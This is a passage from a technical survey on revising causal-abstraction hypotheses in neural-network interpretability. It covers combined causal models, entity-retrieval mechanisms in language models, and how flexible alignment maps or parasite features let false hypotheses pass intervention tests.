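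"Smallest" also depends on what one counts. For swaps of a layer that carries both o3 and o4, M needs only three values: o3 true, both false, and o4 true with o3 false. This is smaller than separate variables for o3 and o4, which have four combinations, but it makes no prediction about replacing o4 alone. If the network keeps o3 and o4 in separate places, the model with separate variables describes it better.

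Manevich and colleagues compare refinements by several standards, including how much detail they add and where they add it. One of their programs sets x to 0, adds 1 three times and then asserts that x is below 10. Either of two refinements can repair an abstraction that is too coarse to prove this. One records x = 0, x = 2 and x = 3 at three points, and the other records x < 8, x < 9 and x < 10. Each adds three facts, but only the bounds would still prove the assertion if x started at 4.

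They also show that, under two of the three standards they study, making the best choice at each step does not always produce the best abstraction overall. A series of minimal splits could therefore leave a high-level model with distinctions it no longer needs. After several revisions, it makes sense to try merging values or removing variables, keeping each simplification that causes no new failure.

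### Causal feature learning

Work on causal feature learning had already produced a rule for when two detailed states should share a high-level value. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) considers images that influence some behaviour, such as whether a neuron fires. Two images belong to the same causal class if changing the picture to either one gives the behaviour the same probability. The high-level cause is a variable with one value for each class. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) defines its range more formally as the quotient of the original range under this equivalence. Having the same effect is a transitive relation, so there is a single coarsest grouping and no need to search for cliques.

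Their main example shows that a feature can predict a behaviour without causing it. Horizontal bars in an image make the behaviour more likely. A hidden factor also makes it more likely and puts vertical bars in the image, so an observer can use both kinds of bar to predict the behaviour. But drawing a vertical bar by hand does not make the behaviour more likely, because it does not affect the hidden factor. Observation therefore separates the images into four classes, one for each combination of bars, while manipulation separates them into only two, those with horizontal bars and those without.

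Chalupka and colleagues prove in their Causal Coarsening Theorem that, in almost all cases, each causal class is a union of observational classes. A researcher can therefore group images by observation and then run one experiment for each group. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the approach to grouping effects as well as causes.

Their method also has a loop driven by failures. A neural network learns the causal classes, then looks for the smallest change to an image that should move it into a different class. An experiment checks whether the changed image has the intended effect, and the result joins the training data either way. In a simulation with horizontal and vertical bars, almost 40 per cent of the changes failed at first, and about 6 per cent failed after 20 rounds. As in CEGAR, the failures provided examples near where the current grouping was wrong.

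Li and colleagues cite this work as a source of similar ideas. Applying it directly to a network would mean treating the activations at a site as the image and the network's answer as the behaviour. Grouping activations by the answers that usually follow them could then reduce the number of swaps. However, the theorem's "almost all" excludes exact coincidences, which logical computations easily produce. Suppose a network computes u AND v, and v is always the opposite of u on ordinary inputs. The answer is then always "false", so grouping by observed answers puts both values of u in one class. But if u is true in the source and v is true in the base, swapping the source's u into the base makes the answer "true".

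The method also does not find o4. At a layer that carries o3 and o4, every activation leads to "true" unless both variables are false, so causal feature learning would find only two classes, the two values of o5. To separate o4 from o3, a researcher has to replace only part of the layer, or find a site like position 77, where the network has computed one of them but not yet the other.

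## Using different high-level models for different inputs

Splitting a variable helps when the network computes every answer the same way but the hypothesis omits a distinction. Other hypotheses fail because the network computes the answer differently for different inputs. Such a hypothesis may be right about some inputs and wrong about the rest, so the revision has to specify which high-level model applies to which inputs.

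Language models often seem to use different mechanisms for different inputs. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made several variants of each of four standard tasks, for example by adding a third person to a sentence or making it passive. They found a circuit for each variant and measured how much of the network's preference for the correct answer it preserved, both on that variant and on other variants of the same task. Across three language models, the two circuits worked on each other's variants in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs just one did, and in 7 neither did. A one-way result may only mean that one circuit contains the other, so the 7 pairs are the clearest sign of different mechanisms.

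A good overall score can hide such a mixture. Rai and colleagues combined addition problems with a task of recalling which item is in which box, and found a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on recall. The circuit they found for addition alone scored −0.17 on recall, and the one for recall alone scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all the connections in the combined-task circuit also appeared in at least one of the other two.

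### Combined causal models

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, define a high-level model that changes with the input. Take k high-level models with the same inputs and outputs but different intermediate variables. Divide the possible inputs into k cells, Δ₁ to Δₖ, so that each input belongs to exactly one cell. The combined model contains all the intermediate variables, and a variable V from model j follows this rule:

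V = the value that model j computes for it, if the input is in Δⱼ; otherwise V = ∅

The null value ∅ means that the variable plays no part for that input. The output follows the mechanism of whichever model is active.

Their main example is a copy of GPT-2 small that they fine-tuned to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. To illustrate the definition, they describe a combined model that adds x and y first when x is at most 3, adds y and z first when x is 4, 5 or 6, and adds all three at once when x is 7 or more.

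| x, y, z | Active variable | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 4 | x + y = 7 | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| 5, 5, 4 | y + z = 9 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| 8, 5, 4 | x + y + z = 17 | 17 |

Pîslar and colleagues tried this because of what they found in the real network. They used DAS to look for each possible intermediate value in a 256-dimensional subspace of each layer. Up to layer 4, they could locate x, y and z separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the complete sum. In between, x + y and z had the highest scores of the partial results, but neither fitted perfectly. They conclude that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs. An imperfect alignment could also produce middling scores, so the conclusion depends on whether dividing the inputs explains the failures better than imperfect alignment does.

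### Assigning inputs to models

To find the cells, Pîslar and colleagues build one graph for each candidate model, much like the interchangeability graph, except that an edge can also count for half. Its weight is 1 if swaps succeed in both directions, 0.5 if they succeed in one, and 0 if they succeed in neither. The average weight within a group of n inputs is then the group's IIA:

IIA = 2 × (sum of the weights) / (n(n − 1))

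The researcher chooses a faithfulness threshold λ, the lowest IIA that a cell may have. A greedy search then assigns the inputs:

1. For each candidate model, rank the unassigned inputs by how well connected they are in that model's graph.
2. Work down the ranking, adding inputs to a group as long as its IIA stays at or above λ.
3. Compare the groups, and assign the largest one to its model.
4. Remove those inputs and repeat until no model can take any more.

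Any remaining inputs go to a model that doesn't specify any intermediate steps. In a small example with eight inputs and λ = 0.4, the search finds a group of five with an IIA of 0.45 and leaves the other three unassigned. The combined model therefore explains five-eighths of the inputs, but its faithfulness on them would be far too low in practice.

The combined model keeps the alignments that DAS learned for the separate models. Each alignment had to fit all inputs, so retraining it only on its own cell might raise the scores, but would also add a risk of overfitting the sample.

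### The trivial model and strength

The model for leftover inputs has one intermediate variable, which holds the final answer, and its output copies that variable. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model. In the addition task, it predicts that the network will give the source's sum after a swap, and the network did so at every layer. The subspace could draw on all the token positions in a layer, and all the information about the input that reaches later layers must pass through that layer. Once the swap has replaced whatever affects the answer, the network gives the source's answer regardless of how it did the addition. A success therefore shows only that 256 dimensions are enough to carry this information.

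A researcher who compared hypotheses by IIA alone would therefore always choose the trivial model, or a model tied with it. Pîslar and colleagues report a second number, strength, to prevent this:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

Assigning every input to the trivial model gives an IIA of 100 per cent and a strength of 0, while using one substantive model for every input gives a strength of 100 per cent and that model's IIA. Combined models fall in between, and lowering λ generally increases strength and reduces faithfulness.

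Software verification has a similar measure. In *Conditional Model Checking*, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2011) propose that when a model checker can't finish, it should return a condition under which the program is known to be correct. A condition that no state satisfies would always be safe to return but useless, like the trivial model, so they prefer the weakest condition possible, the one that covers the most states. In one of their examples, one analysis can verify a loop that runs a million times in one branch of a program but can't handle the multiplication in the other branch, while a second analysis has the opposite problem. The first passes its condition to the second, and together they prove the whole program correct.

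Combined causal models divide inputs among high-level models much as verification divides states among partial results, though neither paper makes the comparison. Each partial result in verification is a proof about every state it covers, whereas a cell's IIA is a score on only the swaps that were run.

### Coverage in the two tasks

Pîslar and colleagues examined layer 7 on the addition task, using thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. At thresholds of 0.9 or higher, pairing a model that holds a single number with one that holds a partial sum covered more of the 1,000 inputs than either did alone. Combining all the models covered the most. The advantage disappeared at 0.8.

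Their second task uses expressions of the form OP₁(OP₂(X) B OP₃(Y)). X and Y are true or false, B is AND or OR, and each OP either negates what follows or leaves it unchanged. These six binary choices give 64 inputs. The following results are for layer 10 with λ = 1, which requires every swap inside a cell to succeed.

| Variables in the two combined models | Best single model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
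| OP₂, and OP₂(X) | at most 50 per cent | 75 per cent |
| OP₂, and OP₁(OP₂(X)) | under 50 per cent | 88 per cent |

The variable OP₁(OP₂(X)) would be useful to a network that applied the outer negation to each part of the expression separately, as De Morgan's laws allow. At a faithfulness threshold of 0.8, every model, single or combined, again covered all the inputs, so combining models increased coverage only at higher thresholds.

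### Whether partitioning only discards failures

The score is perfect partly because some failures are no longer counted, as the search scores only swaps between inputs in the same cell. If the 56 inputs that make up 88 per cent of the Boolean task fall into two cells of 28, there are 2 × 28 × 27 = 1,512 swaps within cells, out of 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible swaps between different inputs, so the perfect score applies to 37.5 per cent of them.

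The combined model makes no prediction for most of the other base-source pairs. In the addition example, suppose the base is (2, 5, 4) and the source is (5, 5, 4). The base's cell needs a value for x + y, but that variable is null for the source, so there is no value to swap in.

Ignoring these swaps can make a wrong hypothesis look correct. Take the formulas o4 = o1 AND o2 and o5 = o4 OR o3, and suppose that a site in a network carries o4, but a researcher believes it carries o1. The researcher's model predicts that the output after a swap will be (o1 from the source AND o2 from the base) OR o3 from the base. This prediction is wrong for 8 of the 64 pairs, all of which have different values of o2 in the base and the source. If the researcher puts inputs with o2 true in one cell and inputs with o2 false in another, and uses the same model for both, every scored swap succeeds. IIA and strength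 are then both 100 per cent, even though the site doesn't carry o1. Replacing o1 with o4 in the model would have made all 64 predictions correct without a partition.

The researcher should therefore also run the swaps between cells. To get a prediction, they can calculate the missing value from the source's inputs, such as x + y = 10 for (5, 5, 4). A single revised model that predicts the results both within and between cells is better than a partition. In their logic task, Li and colleagues treated the failures between groups as a sign of a missing variable.

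The search can also find groups when failures are random. Suppose two high-level models each fail on a random tenth of input pairs. Among 64 inputs, a greedy search would typically find a group of about 20 in which the first model fails on no pair, and about 17 more for the second. Combining the models would appear to raise coverage from 31 to 58 per cent, although the network treats all the inputs alike. The reported figures of 75 and 88 per cent are higher, but the level expected by chance depends on how often each model fails. Running the same search after shuffling the failures among the pairs would show how much of the coverage is due to chance.

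Selection matters less if the partition can predict what will happen with new inputs. This requires a rule that assigns an input to a cell before any swaps are run on it, and swaps between new inputs in the same cell must succeed about as often as the original ones. The cells that Pîslar and colleagues found are lists of inputs without such a rule, and the lists include every possible input, leaving no new ones to test. A fairer test on the addition task would be to build the cells from 800 inputs, learn a rule for membership, and apply it to the other 200, which would still allow 200 × 199 = 39,800 swaps.

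Another safeguard is to group the inputs without looking at the hypothesis's failures. Rai and colleagues cluster inputs by how much each connection in the network contributes to the answer, then look for a separate circuit in each cluster. The clusters can't have been chosen to fit a particular high-level model, since the method doesn't use one. They still may not correspond to different mechanisms, and Rai and colleagues treat them as hypotheses to test.

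### Retrieving an entity by its position

One hypothesis that has gone through several of these revisions concerns how a language model that has read "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" answers the question "Who loves pie?" The usual explanation was positional, meaning that the model locates pie in the second group, then retrieves the person from the second group. As a high-level model, this explanation has a single intermediate variable, the position of the group.

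Earlier experiments supported the explanation for lists of two or three groups, but less strongly for seven. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) extended the lists to 20 groups and swapped the activations at the last token, just before the model retrieves its answer. In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the position from the source input determined the answer when it was near the start or end of the list. For positions in the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, so the model seemed to represent these positions only roughly.

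Li and colleagues later repeated the experiment on the same model with ten groups, using their prompts about filled containers. The interchangeability graph for layer 15 had only 24 per cent of its possible edges. Their search found one group of prompts on which the positional hypothesis worked well, and most of the questions in it were about the start or end of the list. It also found another group, in which most questions were about the middle.

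On new prompts, a classifier given only the position put the first three positions and the last one in the good group. Among the prompts it selected, IIA was 90 per cent and the graph's density was 81 per cent. With sparse-autoencoder features, these figures rose to 98 and 97 per cent. This partition therefore provides a rule that works on new prompts, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found the same weakness by plotting the results for each position.

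The 90 per cent is also hard to explain as an artefact. A swap that did nothing would give the predicted answer only when the base and source asked about the same position, which is about a quarter of pairs if the four positions are equally common. In the groups of English-speaking cities, by contrast, a swap that did nothing would always have passed.

The position rule keeps four positions out of ten, so its strength is about 40 per cent if all positions are equally common. Comparing it with the sparse-autoencoder rule requires knowing that rule's strength too, because a classifier can raise IIA by accepting fewer prompts.

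Grouping inputs may also be the wrong way to describe this failure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the position in the source mattered a great deal, while the position in the base had little effect. A swap from the start of one list into a question about the middle of another should therefore usually work, but the partition excludes it because both prompts must be in the good group. With ten equally common positions, the partition keeps 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of all swaps, whereas a condition on the source alone would keep 40 per cent.

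### The lexical and reflexive mechanisms

The model usually answers questions about the middle of a list correctly, even though the positional hypothesis fails there. To explain how, Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two more mechanisms. In the lexical mechanism, the model carries forward the word in the question and looks for the group that contains it. In the reflexive mechanism, it carries a pointer to the answer word itself.

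The reflexive mechanism makes sense because these models read from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", which comes later, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name already marked with "tea". But the activations at "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can retrieve when the question mentions tea.

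All three mechanisms produce the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so only an intervention can distinguish them. In the following example, the base prompt is a question about what Tim loves, and the source prompt is a question about what Ann loves.

| Position | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

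Ann is second in the source, so if the swapped signal is positional, the model answers "jam", the second item in the base. If the signal is lexical, the model answers "ale", which Ann loves in the base. If it is reflexive, the model answers "pie", the item the signal points to. If the swap has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the swap might have copied the finished answer rather than a pointer to it. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used sources whose answer, such as "cod", did not occur in the base. When they swapped the activations just before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod". This is expected if the swap copied a pointer, since the base contained no "cod" to point to. The same swap one layer later did produce "cod", so the model could give an answer missing from its prompt.

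They then built a model that combines the three mechanisms, citing Pîslar and colleagues for the approach. Let p, l and r be the positions that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. The score for the entity in group i is

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex[l] × 1[i = l] + w_ref[r] × 1[i = r]

Here N is a bell curve centred on p, and each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The width σ depends on p, so the curve can be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The lexical and reflexive signals each have a separate weight for every position. With 20 groups, the formula uses 44 fitted numbers to describe the results for 20³ = 8,000 combinations of p, l and r. For each combination, the researchers ran 150 swaps and averaged the model's probabilities. They fitted the numbers on 70 per cent of the combinations and held out 15 per cent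 for testing.

The following scores are for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on a task about musicians, their instruments and their styles of music. They measure the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

| High-level model | Answer is first in its group | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
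| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, with a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The exact positional hypothesis averages 0.44, which is worse than assigning equal probabilities. Replacing the exact position with a bell curve raises the average to about 0.76 without any new mechanism, so much of the original error came from treating the position as precise. Adding the other two mechanisms raises it to 0.95. The reflexive mechanism matters most when the answer comes first in its group and the lexical one when it comes last, which also fits the left-to-right explanation.

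The 0.95 is a similarity score and can't be compared with an IIA of 95 per cent. It describes averages over 150 swaps, so it doesn't show how often the combined model would predict the answer to a particular prompt. The test combinations were new, but the fitting data had already covered the individual positions.

Evidence from other settings also supports the three mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and tested two of them on ten tasks. The pattern persisted when they added irrelevant sentences between the groups, though with about 10,000 tokens of filler the lexical signal weakened and the positional one became very imprecise in the first half of the list. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, later found separate subspaces for order and for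 word identity in the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the nine models, and of Qwen 3-4B, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues had not included.

In the final high-level model, all three mechanisms contribute to every answer and their influence changes gradually with position, so the model does not divide the inputs into cells. In this case, the partition into ends and middle showed where the positional hypothesis needed revision, and the better explanation then covered both regions with one set of mechanisms.

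## Checking that a revised hypothesis does not pass by a spurious route

After Li and colleagues split o5 into o3 and o4, they ran distributed alignment search (DAS) again to find where the network carried each new variable. Most revisions need another search like this. The activations of GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions, so choosing one direction means setting 767 free parameters, and DAS sets them so that the network's behavior matches the revised hypothesis as often as possible. If the old failures disappear, the hypothesis may have improved, but the search may also have found a direction that produces the predicted answers by a route the network does not normally use.

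Once a CEGAR tool has split a state, the existential rule fixes every transition. A revised high-level model in interpretability is not constrained in this way, and can pass every test that the previous version failed and still be false.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

The risk depends on which alignment maps the search may use. DAS allows only rotations and reflections, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider maps that can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They prove that some such map aligns any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network, given five assumptions:

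- The possible inputs are countable, which is true of text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The map in the proof works much like a lookup table. It gives every input its own value on every new coordinate, so any one coordinate identifies the input. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. This combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so the map can send it back to any unused activation, and the proof uses one from which the network gives the predicted answer. The logic task has eight inputs and therefore 64 pairs of base and source. The map can assign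 56 of them freely. In the other eight, the base and source are the same and the swap changes nothing, so the network has to solve the task by itself.

Sutter and colleagues tested this in practice using small invertible neural networks as alignment maps. They repeated the hierarchical equality experiment, in which a network determines whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. With rotations, the hypothesis that the network computes a separate result for each pair scored much lower in the third layer than in the first. With the more flexible maps, it scored nearly 100 per cent in every layer, so the scores no longer appeared to show where the computation happens. The most flexible map exceeded 80 per cent even on a network with random weights.

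They then studied language models completing a sentence with the right name. Their hypothesis had one intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. Flexible maps aligned this hypothesis perfectly with randomly initialised models from Pythia, a family of open language models, at all four sizes from 31 to 410 million parameters. The maps also aligned it, less accurately, with the two smallest models after training, although those models never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout training. Scores for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

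The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and training may not find it. One rival hypothesis for the equality task, in which the network only copies the first object, stayed at about 50 per cent with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for this hypothesis.

The most useful experiment for a refinement loop used networks whose algorithms were known in advance. The task combines three conditions, p, q and r, and two equivalent formulas solve it. The researchers trained two networks, one to use each formula, then tested both formulas on both networks.

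| Formula the network uses | IIA of that formula with rotations | IIA of the rival with rotations | IIA of the rival with flexible maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p AND q) OR (q AND r) | about 100 per cent | about 75 per cent | almost the same as the true formula |
| q AND (p OR r) | about 100 per cent | about 65 per cent | 100 per cent |

Failed interventions expose the wrong formula when the maps are rotations, but flexible maps leave hardly any failures, so the loop would accept whichever formula the researcher tried first. However, a test that uses rotations can reject a true hypothesis if the network stores a variable non-linearly, as some networks appear to do. The paper's title refers to this dilemma, but the paper offers no general rule for choosing between the two risks.

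### Parasite features

A false hypothesis can also pass with a linear map. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The experiment adds one neuron that records the subject's gender. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. Now suppose somebody makes the absurd claim that gender controls the verb, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". A linear map can combine the new neuron with the direction that controls verb number, and swapping along the combined direction then changes the verb according to the subject's gender.

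Real models don't need the extra neuron, because they already have directions that separate inputs by features irrelevant to the task. A parasite feature combines two directions that have nothing to do with each other in the model's normal computation:

- A discriminative direction separates the inputs into two classes, such as masculine and feminine subjects.
- A steering direction changes the output in a predictable way when something pushes the activations far enough along it.

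The linear map reads the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction and writes it along the steering direction:

new activation = base activation + d × w

Here d is the difference along the discriminative direction, and w is a direction that includes a chosen amount of the steering direction.

In a made-up case with two coordinates, the gender coordinate is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the number coordinate is −1 for both because both are singular. The model writes "are" if the number coordinate is above 0.5 and "is" if it is below −0.5. Swapping from "woman" into "man" changes the gender coordinate by d = 2. If w adds one unit of number for each unit of gender, the number coordinate goes from −1 to +1 and the model writes "are". Neither input was plural, so the plural value came from the map.

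A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. If that direction were at 45 degrees to both coordinates, the same swap would move the number coordinate only from −1 to 0, which is not enough. If the gender coordinates were −2 and +2, the swap would move the number coordinate to +1, and the rotation would succeed too.

The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives general conditions under which a linear map can do this. Both directions must exist and must not be parallel. The two classes must be far apart along the discriminative direction compared with the variation within each class. Ordinary activations must lie far enough from the steering thresholds. The map must amplify the difference between classes enough to change the output, but not so much that variation within a class changes it too. A second theorem covers rotations, which can't amplify and so need a wider gap between the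 classes.

The proof shows that swaps within a class leave the output unchanged, so the output after a swap matches the hypothesis only if the model's ordinary output does. In the gender example it doesn't, because the model writes "is" after "the woman" with or without a swap from another feminine subject. Ordinary sentences therefore refute the absurd claim. A false hypothesis that agrees with the model's ordinary behaviour is much harder to detect.

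Sutter and colleagues ran the gender test on Pythia-1b. They trained the alignment on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new pairs. For swaps within a gender, the target was "no change". Their maps rotated the whole layer and then linearly stretched two coordinates, which made them only slightly more flexible than the maps in DAS. Swaps with these maps strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs, and plain rotations did so less consistently.

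In GPT-2 Medium, ordinary rotations made gender control the verb as well as the stretched maps did. Rotations multiplied the odds of the targeted verb form by about 13, and the stretched maps by about 12. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5b, the stretched maps did better, multiplying the odds by about 17, compared with 8 for rotations.

To see how the Pythia-1b alignment worked, they moved test sentences to points across the two-dimensional subspace and recorded how the output changed. The sentences separated by gender along one diagonal, while the output changed from singular to plural along the other. For comparison, they fitted a true hypothesis, that the subject's number controls the verb's number. In that alignment, the singular and plural sentences lay inside the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively.

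### The carry in two-digit addition

The second test concerns a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, which a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed. It holds that language models add two-digit numbers by computing the sum of the ones digits, the sum of the tens digits, and a variable that records whether to carry one. If the base is 27 + 64, which carries, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 per cent of these additions right, but researchers using rotations had failed to find the carry variable in it.

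With the slightly more flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues found an alignment that scored well on 1,000 new pairs at layer 20. In a refinement loop, this would look like a successful repair, as if the old failures had come from the alignment and a better one had removed them. But the map of outputs had the same crossed pattern as in the gender test. The carry separated the problems along one diagonal, and the answer changed by ten along the other.

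They then removed the two-dimensional subspace from the layer's activations and let the model continue.

| Activations at layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Intact | 99.1 per cent |
| Without the subspace that the alignment found | 98.8 per cent |
| Without a random two-dimensional subspace (ten trials) | 99.12 ± 0.13 per cent |

Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 require a carry. If all digits are equally common, a model that lost the carry information would get a large share of its answers wrong, far more than three in a thousand. Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for missing components, so a small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the subspace.

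In another control, the same kind of map was trained to make the answer change by n instead of ten when the carry changed, for every n from 1 to 9. Each version succeeded on at least 96.6 per cent of swaps. Losing a carry does not change a sum by three, so a high score for ten is little evidence that the model uses a carry variable. But the control does not show that the model lacks one, since the model could still represent the carry in a non-linear form.

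The argument depends on the two directions being unrelated, and the paper has no formal test for this. It offers two conditions, either of which should usually be enough: the features are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect the threshold on the other. The first condition fits gender and verb number well. A carry and a change of ten are related in arithmetic, so the case for calling the carry alignment parasitic depends mainly on the experiments.

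### The earlier dispute over subspace illusions

Researchers had already argued about a narrower version of the problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping a subspace can activate a normally dormant pathway. In their illusion, the subspace combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs but has no effect later in the network with one that could change the output but has the same value on both inputs.

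Their toy network has three hidden units with values x, 0 and x, and it outputs twice the second unit plus the third. It therefore copies its input, using only the third unit. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping along the direction that combines the first two units equally changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the source input had replaced the base input, although the third unit still holds the base's value.

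Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect in real language models. In a task that required completing a sentence with the right name, DAS found a direction that seemed to carry the position of a name, in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They argued that such directions are probably common in layers of that type. They still used DAS to find another direction for the same information elsewhere in the network, and further experiments supported this second direction.

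Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". They agreed that the geometry would be common, but saw it as a fact about how networks represent information. They also criticised the test for illusions, which splits a direction into a part that the next layer can read and a part that it can't. The test classes a direction as illusory if swapping only the readable part has a much smaller effect than swapping the whole direction. Wu and colleagues showed that the third unit of the toy network, which is the correct answer, fails this test because swapping its readable part gives 1.8 instead of 5.

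This counterexample depends on how the readable part is scaled. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to unit length. They expect this to strengthen their case, but working through the arithmetic shows that it weakens it.

| Direction | Output after the full swap | Readable part at its original length | Readable part at unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit (correct) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
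| First two units combined (illusory) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The correct direction looks worse than the illusory one at the original length, and both pass at unit length. Because the toy network has a single output, only one direction is readable, and the test cannot distinguish the correct direction from the illusory one at either length.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from the name task. The directions that DAS found in those layers had an IIA of only 0.0 to 4.2 per cent, although GPT-2 solved 91.6 per cent of the examples. They read this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much a swap changes the relative probability of the two names, even if the answer stays the same. A loop that required a high IIA would have rejected those directions anyway.

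This defence doesn't work for the carry alignment, which scored highly on new problems. Parasite features are also more general than the earlier illusions. Their discriminative direction may have real effects elsewhere in the network, and their steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. A swap can therefore leave the activations within their normal range, and the checks for unusual activations would not flag them.

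### Several perfect explanations of one network

A hypothesis can also pass without a flexible map, because more than one explanation can pass the same tests. The experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* used a network small enough to search completely, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The alignments assigned variables to sets of individual neurons, with no learned rotation.

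The researchers tested two high-level models of XOR. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then requires both to be true. The other computes "B but not A" and "A but not B", then requires at least one to be true. Both reached an IIA of 100 per cent, and together they had 159 perfect alignments. Starting instead from the network's structure, the researchers found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

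CEGAR's final abstraction also depends on which splits the tool makes, but different splits can't lead to contradictory verdicts on a property that CEGAR can verify, because every resulting abstraction over-approximates the same system. The two XOR models, however, describe the network as computing different intermediate results. It might compute both sets, but we can't conclude that from the perfect scores.

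XOR is an extreme case because it has only four logical inputs and one output, which leaves few ways for a wrong model to fail. In the larger task with p, q and r, rotations did separate the two equivalent formulas. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also questions whether an explanation has to be unique. If a researcher only wants to predict or control the network, either model may be enough. A refinement loop meant to find the network's actual algorithm needs to test the known rival models after each revision, even when the current model has no failures left.

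### Checks after each revision

The experiments suggest five checks, none of which is sufficient alone. The first is to fix the class of alignment maps, the subspace size and the amount of training before the loop begins, so that a revision can't pass merely because its search had more freedom than the last one. Variables that the revision leaves unchanged can keep their old alignments. Some hypotheses can still pass by a spurious route under this restriction, as the rotations in GPT-2 Medium showed. The restriction can also reject a true hypothesis if the network stores the variable in a form that the chosen maps can't recover.

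A deliberately absurd hypothesis shows how much the chosen maps can fit. The researcher trains it at the same site, with the same maps and a similar number of pairs. It should agree with the network on ordinary inputs, like the rule that changes a sum by three when the carry changes, or it will be too easy to refute. If it scores about as well as the real hypothesis, the real score is not evidence for the variable, though the real hypothesis may still be true. A low score is less informative because the network may lack a steering direction for that particular output, so it is better to try several absurd hypotheses.

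Testing on unseen inputs exposes alignments that have memorised their training data, but only if the inputs differ enough from that data. In the 2025 experiments by Sutter and colleagues, flexible alignment maps fitted a random network perfectly when the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training data. When the names were all new too, the maps failed on the random network but still fitted the trained one perfectly.

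Parasite features can pass this check, because a direction that separates familiar inputs often separates new ones too. In another *Parasite Features* experiment, an alignment made a review's topic (food or entertainment) control whether Llama-3.1-8B called the review positive or negative. The test reviews used nouns and adjectives that were absent from training, and the swaps still multiplied the odds of the targeted label by about 37. Repeated use also weakens the check. If a researcher keeps revising the hypothesis until it passes on the held-out names, those names have become part of the search, and the next round needs new ones.

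Ablation tests whether the network needs the subspace. The researcher removes it and compares the drop in the network's ordinary accuracy with the drop from removing random subspaces of the same size. Ablation can miss a subspace that the network normally uses, because backup components can compensate for its loss. It can also seem to support a false hypothesis. The subspace in the gender test includes a direction that controls verb number, so removing the subspace might well damage real number agreement. This would show that the network uses part of the subspace, but not that gender controls the verb.

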